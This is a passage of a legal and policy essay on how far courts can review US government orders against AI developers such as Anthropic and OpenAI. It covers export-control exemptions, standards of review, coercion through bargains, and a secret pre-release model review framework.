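Anthropic could dispute Hegseth's motives because judges could examine his designations, and its victory in San Francisco mattered because Judge Lin could cancel one of them. How much review a company gets depends heavily on which power the government uses. Two courts ruled on whether to suspend Hegseth's designations within a month of Anthropic's lawsuits, but no court ever ruled on the customer's lawsuit against Lutnick's export order.

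### The argument for review

Lawyers often treat unreviewable power as illegitimate almost by definition. The reasoning behind this is roughly:

1. Officials sometimes make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers.
2. Only a body independent of those officials can reliably detect this.
3. Detecting a bad decision protects nobody unless someone can undo it.
4. A power is not legitimate if the people subject to it have no protection against its misuse.
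5. So a power is not legitimate unless an independent body can examine its use and undo it.

Few people deny that officials make mistakes, but judges make them too. A reviewing judge can normally stop an order but not issue one, so a bad order survives review only if both the official and the judge get it wrong. But judges will also sometimes cancel good orders. Cancelling an order against a model that helps people attack power stations could do far more harm than keeping a harmless model offline for a month. This risk is a good reason to keep some orders in force while a judge considers them, but a weaker reason to have no judicial review.

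The second step is hard because judges know little about AI and often cannot see secret intelligence. Justice Jackson, who later wrote a famous opinion against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, argued in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948) that it would be intolerable for courts to overturn a president's decision without seeing the secret information behind it.

One way to let judges review decisions based on secret information is to show it to them. In *The National Security Administrative State*, the Georgetown law professor Donohue (2026) cites the American statute on foreign terrorist organisations, under which judges check whether a listing has enough support in the record or in classified material that the government submits to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2013, in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had listed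 as a supporter of terrorism. It held that judges must decide without any secret evidence that the authorities refuse to show them.

A judge who sees secret evidence usually hears only the government's explanation of it, which is a handicap. But a judge can find many faults without technical or secret knowledge. Lin did not have to understand how Claude works to notice that the government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model on the Pentagon's systems.

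Judges are also unelected. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Jeremy Waldron argues that when citizens of a working democracy disagree about rights, letting a few judges overrule the legislature gives those judges far more say than anyone else. His argument is about courts that strike down legislation, and he expressly leaves aside review of executive actions, such as Lutnick's letter. A judge who cancelled the letter because the export statute does not cover chatbots would be enforcing what Congress voted for, and Congress could amend the statute if it disagreed. Waldron's objection has more force when a judge relies on the Constitution, since Congress cannot reverse that ruling by passing a law.

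Courts sometimes undo a decision too late to help, so the third step does not always hold. The Hungarian judges won their case after other people had taken their jobs. An AI model may be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit reaches trial. Interim orders are the usual remedy, and they can be quick. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Even a late ruling can restrain the next official, if somebody keeps the case going long enough to get one.

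The argument allows for reviewing bodies other than an ordinary court. A tribunal of judges and engineers with security clearances might do the job better. An inspector general, who can investigate and report but cannot cancel anything, would satisfy the second step but not the third. The argument does rule out giving an official the final say on whether he has used his own powers properly.

### How strict review can be

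Suppose a tester gets a coding model to write working malware, and an agency orders the developer to take the model down worldwide. The standard of review determines what the agency would have to show a judge.

The lowest grade is no review at all, which the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus calls a legal black hole in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). The agency does not have to show a court anything, and the developer can only persuade the agency or obey it.

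The next form of review covers only acts beyond an agency's legal power, and lawyers call it ultra vires review. The agency has to point to a law that gives it authority over models, but it does not have to show that the tester was right or that a patch would have failed. Even this claim is hard to win in American courts. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and said that a challenger must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

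The APA's "arbitrary and capricious" test also requires the agency to have reasoned properly. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, reasoning that carmakers would install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

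An agency's decision fails the *State Farm* test if:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- its explanation is too implausible to count as a difference of view or a product of expertise.

The judge does not ask whether she would have made the same decision. In the malware example, the agency would need a record showing what the tester did, why the agency rejected a patch, and probably why it left similar models alone. With that record, it could win even if most engineers thought its decision was mistaken.

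European courts often apply a stricter test, proportionality. The government must show that the measure serves a legitimate aim and is suitable for achieving it, that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the benefit. The agency would therefore have to show why narrower measures, such as blocking the dangerous requests or suspending only the coding feature, would not work as well as a worldwide withdrawal.

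*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) shows how this can work in a security case. In 2009 the British Treasury barred the country's financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, saying that the bank's services helped Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court cancelled the order by five votes to four. The majority found that the risk came from banking with Iran in general, and that the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank. An AI developer forced to withdraw a model over a weakness that its rivals' models share could make much the same argument. The four dissenting judges thought the Treasury should have more discretion over how to put pressure on Iran. A court that second-guesses every choice of target may end up running the policy itself.

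### Deference on facts and on law

The outcome of a review depends on the formal test and on how much the court defers to officials, which varies among courts. A court defers when it accepts an official's judgment without deciding the question afresh.

The standard American authority on national security is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base when the Navy refused him a security clearance, largely because of his criminal record. He appealed to a civil-service board, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not decide whether the refusal was justified. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgment for the people responsible for protecting them.

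Government lawyers now cite *Egan* in disputes that have nothing to do with clearances. This has some merit, because an official may see a pattern across many intelligence reports that no judge will have time to learn, and a judge who guesses wrong about an attack doesn't have to deal with it. But the opinion allowed for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress did so for section 4713, one of the two statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic, by sending challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit.

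If a court accepts whatever the government asserts, it reviews the government's decisions in name only. Dyzenhaus calls this a grey hole and thinks it worse than a black hole, where there is no review at all, because the government also gets a judge's approval. He may be too pessimistic. Even a deferential court usually makes officials explain their decision in writing, and a bad explanation is hard to defend once the other side's lawyers have read it.

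For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now decide the best reading themselves, although they still defer to agencies on facts and policy. So a judge would form her own view of whether answering a prompt is an export, but would give the Commerce Department more latitude on how dangerous the answers are.

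*Loper Bright* may matter less for security agencies than this suggests. Donohue warns against overstating its immediate impact on them. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) predicts that courts will probably keep upholding the Commerce Department's broad use of the phrase "national security" to put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what others may export to them. *Loper Bright* also interpreted the APA's chapter on judicial review, from which Congress has exempted most export decisions.

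### The exemption for export controls

One sentence in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions that officials exercise under the main export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review. The exceptions are civil penalties and part of the law on foreign boycotts.

Because of the exception for penalties, the Commerce Department can fine a company for an export violation only after notice and a hearing on the record. Under the U.S. Code, the fine can be $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. Oddly, the department can stop the same company from exporting its main product to the entire world without notice or a hearing.

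The 1979 export law had a similar exemption, in the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, but it came with a statement that Congress wanted a meaningful chance for public comment on new controls as far as practicable. Section 4821 has no such statement. The President must explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two congressional committees in advance, but a letter to one company does not change the regulations. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to avoid the delay of public rulemaking.

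Congress had reasons to exclude judicial review of export decisions. If Commerce had to publish a proposed ban on selling some chip to China and then defend it in court for a year, Chinese buyers would spend that year stockpiling the chip. Export decisions can also be part of negotiations with other governments, which a judge could upset without knowing it. And since elected legislators chose to exclude review, a follower of Waldron might say that judges should respect that choice. But Congress also put limits into the export law, and without review there may be nobody to enforce them.

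The Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) shows how much the exemption removes from court review. In January 2020 the State Department took certain firearms and the computer files for 3D-printing guns off its list of controlled weapons, and Commerce began regulating them the same day. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued under the APA, fearing that the files would spread. They had a decent procedural complaint, because Commerce's final rule contained a new provision on gun files posted online that was not in the version it published for comment. A trial judge blocked the State Department's half of the transfer, partly for that reason.

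The appeals court reversed him by two votes to one. It presumed that people can challenge agency decisions in court unless there is "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress intended otherwise, and it found that evidence in both statutes. For Commerce, it also relied on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The APA normally gives that consent, but Congress had exempted export controls from the APA, so the Ninth Circuit concluded that these decisions were "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the new system would escape appropriate oversight. The states wanted stricter controls, so the exemption can block challenges from people who think Commerce is too lax as easily as those from companies that think it is too harsh.

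The states had brought only APA claims, so the ruling did not settle what happens to other claims, some of which older doctrine may still allow. Courts treat an official who violates the Constitution or exceeds his statutory powers as no longer acting for the government, so sovereign immunity does not protect him and courts can order him to stop. Courts also do not lightly assume that Congress meant to exclude constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he said that he was gay. The Supreme Court let him bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the director's discretion.

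The claim that an official exceeded his powers is the harder of the two to win. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over allegations of forced labour. The company argued that the export law did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of a specific statutory command. Under that standard, Commerce can win even if a judge thinks its reading of the law is probably wrong.

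Constitutional claims do not depend on the APA, and in one case the lack of judicial review counted against the government. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish encryption software he had written. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech, partly because it had no firm time limits and no judicial review of refusals. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the ruling is no longer precedent. An AI developer could make the same argument, but would first have to persuade a court that the Constitution protects its model, or the model's answers, as speech.

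### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech was well placed to test all this in court. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and runs them on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

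Legion had to show that it could sue over an order addressed to someone else. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would likely remedy. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5. Losing that access was a concrete injury. Causation was simple for the Canadian programmers because the order itself covered them. The Americans lost access only because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, which the government could have argued was Anthropic's own decision.

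Recent cases favour the customer on standing. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emission rules that applied only to carmakers, because pushing carmakers towards electric cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. Anthropic's response to the June order was at least as predictable, and the company plainly wanted to turn the model back on. Anthropic's foreign employees would probably have had standing as well. A Brazilian hospital that lost access might have suffered more than Legion, but the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the American Constitution, so the hospital would have had little to argue.

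On the merits, Legion claimed that the order went beyond the export law, IEEPA and the APA. The APA claim faced the exemption for functions exercised "under" the export law. Legion could have replied that an order outside that law is not exercised under it, but courts would be wary of this argument because it would remove the exemption whenever a plaintiff alleged that Commerce had broken the law. Legion's best argument was probably the one about informational materials, which the Harvard Law Review traced to five paragraphs of the complaint. IEEPA specifically prohibits controls on such materials, and the Supreme Court requires a specific prohibition when ordinary review is unavailable. Legion would still have had to persuade a judge that this prohibition also limited an order under the export law.

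No judge ruled on Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Legion might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and asked the courts to end his lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list. Lutnick could likewise have sent another letter. But Legion had regained access to the model, and a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers to set a precedent for others.

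Anthropic had its own reasons not to sue. It was negotiating with the officials who controlled the order, and when reporters asked about Legion's case, it pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company that expects to need an agency's goodwill may prefer a quick settlement to a useful precedent. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the settlement, reached through private letters, produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

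### A wind farm and a phone maker

Two Chinese-owned companies did take security decisions to judgment and won, on quite different grounds.

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 it bought four small firms that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the firms. Neither showed Ralls the evidence. The company pointed out that other foreign-made turbines already stood near the same airspace.

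The U.S. statute on foreign investment review provided that the President's actions in such cases "shall not be subject to judicial review". China's Foreign Investment Law of 2019 similarly makes decisions in its own security reviews final. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review whether Ralls had received due process, because Congress had not clearly excluded constitutional claims about procedure. The court could not review the President's judgment that Ralls's wind farms posed a security risk.

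The court held that Ralls had been denied due process. Before taking its property, the government had to tell the company about the official action, give it access to the unclassified evidence, and let it respond, but could keep the classified evidence secret. Judge Henderson wrote the opinion and, twelve years later, dissented in Anthropic's case.

This ruling gave Ralls documents and a chance to reply, but it did not return the wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015, and no court ever examined whether the turbines posed a threat. An AI company would face a further limit. Ralls succeeded because it already owned property under Oregon law, but courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could say that it owned its models and had contracts to supply them, but an order that only restricts exports might not count as taking either of them.

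Xiaomi, one of the world's largest smartphone makers, won in court because the government's reasoning was inadequate. On 14 January 2021, six days before President Trump's first term ended, the Pentagon listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an executive order, Americans would soon have to stop buying its shares and later sell any they held.

The Pentagon gave two main grounds for listing Xiaomi. The company was investing in 5G networks and AI, which have military uses, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for builders of "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing on 12 March, three days before the ban on buying shares was due to begin. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the same award, including leaders of an infant-formula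 company. The statute covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military, and he read that phrase as requiring effective control. Neither ground came close to showing that the military had such control over Xiaomi.

The government's lawyers asked for deference on national security. Contreras agreed that courts owe such deference but doubted that national security was much at stake, since the Pentagon had not used its power to list companies for almost twenty years. In May the Biden administration agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

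The judge read a short memo and compared it with the statute, which is roughly what *State Farm* requires. He did not need inside knowledge of China's military or to evaluate a phone network. But he could review the decision this way only because the Pentagon had acted under a law without an APA exemption. If Commerce had put Xiaomi on the Entity List for the same two reasons, the company would have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its power or violated the Constitution, and thin reasoning alone would not have shown either.

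Xiaomi's win is not typical either. In 2025 a judge in the same courthouse upheld the listing of another Chinese company, Hesai, under a newer statute with a broader definition. Hesai had to appeal to establish that the Pentagon should have given it notice before listing it.

### The wider pattern

Donohue places such cases in a much larger body of law. The APA has four exceptions for security. Military commissions and authority exercised in the field in wartime do not count as agencies. Military and foreign-affairs functions are exempt from the rules on public comment and on formal hearings. The APA's general consent to lawsuits does not extend to the excluded military bodies. The Supreme Court has also held that the President is not an agency, so nobody can use the APA to challenge a decision that is legally his, although courts can still review whether it is constitutional. A government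 that wanted less scrutiny of its AI orders would therefore have a reason to let the President issue them himself.

Despite all this, Donohue finds hundreds of cases in which people have used the APA against security agencies, over matters from border security to frozen assets. Courts have narrowed the foreign-affairs exception over time and have ruled against the government often enough to change its behaviour. In 2014, for example, a court in Oregon held that people on the No Fly List had no adequate way to challenge their listing, and the government rewrote the procedure. Her evidence contradicts the common belief that judges stay out of national security. It is weaker evidence about unpublished letters, because a count of court cases cannot include decisions that nobody challenged.

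Congress could give AI companies more than this patchwork. A proposal in War on the Rocks for an emergency power over AI models, for example, includes proportionality and judicial review. Under present law, the review available depends mostly on which form of action the government picks:

| Action | Review available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under US export law | Notice and a hearing on the record before the fine | The exception restores the hearing but not, in plain terms, the APA's judicial review |
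| Fine on a general-purpose AI developer under the EU AI Act | Full review: the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it | EU cases often take years |
| Refusal of a US export licence | Appeal inside Commerce; in court, constitutional claims and plain excess of power | Endless delay may never become a refusal |
| "Is informed" letter | In court, the same claims as for a refusal | The letter is private, and the company may prefer to negotiate |
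| Supply-chain-risk designation | Legal power, reasonableness and constitutional claims | Deference on security |
| Telephone call | Usually none, unless the company can prove unconstitutional coercion | There may be no record and no formal decision to cancel |

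## Threats, bargains and voluntary commitments

Courts rarely review what officials ask of companies by telephone, partly because the companies usually agree. In 2025 and 2026, the US government got a lot from technology companies by agreement. Intel sold it shares, OpenAI held back a model when officials asked, and six companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House.

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to it, and an inspector may read a company's files if the company agrees. But the bank clerk in H. L. A. Hart's example also agrees to hand over the money, because a gunman threatens to shoot him. Whether a company's agreement gives the government any right depends on what would have happened if the company had refused.

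### Threats, offers and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard account in his essay *Coercion* (1969). He compared a proposal with a baseline, which is how things would have gone for the recipient if nobody had made the proposal. A threat leaves her worse off than the baseline if she refuses, while an offer leaves her at the baseline if she refuses and better off if she accepts. For example, a minister makes an offer if he promises that government engineers will test a company's model in return for early access to it. If he adds that the company's data-centre permit will otherwise be delayed, he has made a threat.

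Nozick noticed that the baseline could be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the owner should not be beating anyone. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the recipient prefers, which would make the owner's proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, used a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal is coercive only if it would leave someone with less than she has a right to.

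Whether a government's proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the company's baseline, which is hard to establish because the government controls so much of it. An official can ban a product in April and propose in August to allow it in return for a concession. That proposal is an offer when compared with the company's position under the ban, but a threat when compared with its position before the ban.

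The government also deals with the same company in several roles. As a regulator, it owes the company a decision on the merits. As a customer, it doesn't owe anyone a contract, although it may not drop a contractor for its opinions. As an investor, it may bargain for the lowest price it can get. Problems arise when an official uses one role to gain something in another, such as holding up a permit to get cheaper shares. A reasonable way to find the baseline is to ask, for each power separately, what an official using it for its proper purpose would have done after the company refused. If refusing would have left the company no worse off than that baseline, it had a real choice.

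One could object that this reasoning is circular, because we have to know what the government may rightfully do before we can call its proposal coercive. A finding of coercion is therefore not independent evidence that the government acted wrongly. This matters less in practice, because statutes and contracts already settle many entitlements. The hard cases arise when the law gives an official so much discretion that nobody can say what the company was entitled to.

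### Deals with Nvidia and Intel

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. In August the department began issuing licences. President Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent of the revenue from these sales and had settled for 15. AMD, a smaller rival, accepted the same share for its own chip. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

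In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the US government got 25 percent of the sales revenue. The government gave this a legal form in January 2026 by imposing a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to buyers abroad. Nvidia said in February that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales in China.

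The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. The 15 percent share looked much like an export tax or a licence fee, although chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China may not count as American exports. The tariff improved on this in that its rate is public and it rests on a statute. But that statute is meant to protect the country from harmful imports, and these chips are leaving the country.

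American property law has a test for conditions of this kind. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The agency was concerned that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple because a footpath along the beach would not help drivers see the sea. It held that a condition must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would, and that otherwise it amounts to extortion.

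*Nollan* does not govern exports, but its test is a fair one to apply to Nvidia. If the H20 would help China's military, paying the US Treasury 15 percent does not make the chip less dangerous, and if it would not, Commerce had no security reason to refuse the licence. The administration's defenders can answer that the risk was moderate and that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. That argument supports granting the licence whether or not Nvidia pays.

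Intel's case involved a grant instead of a licence. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Tan kept his job, and by January 2026 Intel's shares traded at roughly twice what the government had paid.

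If Intel was going to meet the conditions of its grants, it gave up a tenth of the company for money it would have received anyway, but if it was likely to miss them, the government's offer was generous. The demand for Tan's resignation is easier to judge, because a president has no power to dismiss a private company's chief executive. Intel was therefore entitled to negotiate without facing that demand.

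### How American courts tell persuasion from coercion

American courts have developed the law on informal government pressure mainly in speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books, and the distributor stopped selling them. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, and the state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission because people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threat of prosecution. But the Court did not forbid officials to consult privately with distributors about how to comply with the law.

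*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo. The NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in their unrelated legal violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It discussed four factors that lower courts use to tell persuasion from coercion, none of which decides a case alone:

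1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener;
3. whether the listener perceived a threat;
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

Lloyd's had apparently broken New York insurance law, so by Nozick's test Vullo may have made it an offer of leniency in return for dropping the NRA as a client. The Court held that this made no difference, because an official can use an inducement as well as a threat to suppress someone else's speech. A bargain can therefore leave the company better off and still wrong a third party. The NRA gained little from its victory, because in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages since the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

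A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court showed in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) how hard such pressure is to challenge. Two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to sue. They had not shown that a particular official's pressure caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun doing so before the officials got involved. To obtain an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen to them again. In *Constitutional Collision*, the law firm MBHB expects people who allege government censorship of an AI model's output to have similar trouble linking the output to government pressure.

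### The review of models before release

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review for AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order disclaims mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a court could enforce.

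The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, not before release to the public. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law professor J. Benton Heath points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long a model may stay with such partners. He also cites press reports that the government had planned on 90 days and cut the period to win over sceptical companies, which is some evidence that the companies could bargain.

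Ten days after the order, Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's two models offline. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

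Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the liberal think tank, considers the review voluntary in name only. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the review "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish it. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reported in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even these companies had not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief the industry. Companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the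 terms, and such consent would give the government little right to enforce them.

On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. His questions include which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help a developer or an attacker prepare for it. But Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests officials could keep the tests classified and publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

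On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone seek federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that courts cannot review action they cannot identify. The group asked for the terms, the participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified tests. The complaint also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July without naming its members or legal authority.

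On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which relays a letter posted by Protect Democracy. To withhold that document, the government claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications.

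The claim about classified information is surprising because a White House official had defended the secrecy in August by saying that unclassified material need not go to everyone. The exemption for internal communications is also hard to apply to a document that, according to the complaint, officials shared with companies. The government may be able to justify withholding particular passages, and a judge can read the records privately to check.

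### Applying the *Vullo* factors to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's limited launch is a useful test because the company attributed it to a government request. Suppose someone claimed officials had coerced OpenAI.

The factor of words and tone favours the government, based on what is publicly known. OpenAI said the request was part of its "ongoing engagement" with officials. But nobody has published the officials' own words, and OpenAI needs their goodwill, so its polite account is weak evidence of how polite they were.

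Commerce's regulatory authority points towards coercion. The department had just forced a competitor's models offline, and lawyers' doubts about its legal power would not have reassured OpenAI much, since no court had intervened. Formal power is not required for a finding of coercion, because the Rhode Island commission had none over distributors and still lost its case.

Whether OpenAI felt threatened is harder to judge. The company changed a launch it had already planned, and Altman was openly unhappy about it, but he did not say that he felt threatened. A company can dislike a request and still find it reasonable. OpenAI might have worried about its own model's hacking ability, or wanted to keep a good customer.

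No public evidence shows that an official mentioned adverse consequences. Conner regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and under *Vullo* a threat need not be explicit. Still, a judge would want evidence connecting that action to the government's dealings with OpenAI, such as an official mentioning Anthropic while talking to OpenAI. Without that requirement, every lawful enforcement action would turn the agency's later requests into threats.

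The official's power and OpenAI's reaction suggest pressure, but evidence of what anyone said is missing. A claimant might get past the first stage of a lawsuit by alleging specific remarks, as the NRA did, but would also have to show that releasing a model is protected speech. OpenAI does not seem to want to sue. A customer could prove the cause of the delay more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could prove theirs, because OpenAI announced the cause. But the delay ended within weeks, so the customer would struggle to show that another was likely.

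### Whether flexible control escapes the law

Soon after the June order, Heath described it as part of what he calls the "Chokepoint State". He takes the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states gain power by controlling access to crucial points in economic networks. In Heath's account, the Trump administration controls such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules, and uses its discretion to avoid rulemaking and, where it can, the courts. Under the order, the chokepoint is early access to the best models. The NSA decides in secret which models count, and officials and developers decide together who gets early access to them.

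Heath thinks the largest companies may like this arrangement because they help design the rules and can keep out competitors by becoming or choosing "trusted partners". The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for that status, and Heath takes this advice as a sign of patronage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a related point about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run and were largely left out of the preview of the framework.

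The administration also has a serious case for the 30-day review. A model's hacking ability can change with each release, while an ordinary federal regulation often takes more than a year to issue. The review gives agencies a chance to find and fix weaknesses in hospitals and power companies before attackers can use the model. The process needs no new law, and officials can change it after each review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review may detect vulnerabilities earlier, though it warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that testing agreements made before the June order between a federal standards institute and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency either.

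In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach". If the review really is voluntary, Heath's complaint about missing rulemaking is much weaker, because agencies do not normally need a regulation to review models that companies choose to submit.

The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer that declined it, released its model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has done this, because the government has not named the participants. The only frontier models the government is publicly known to have forced offline belonged to a company that, by Sacks's account, had just refused an official request. The administration could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the seven pages and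 promising that refusal alone would not lead to an export order.

A compulsory system might even leave companies freer in Pettit's sense. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one by the NSA, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers could no longer choose whether to take part, but if the law set out the duty and the penalties clearly, they would not have to guess how the government might respond if they refused a favour.

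### The White House Accord

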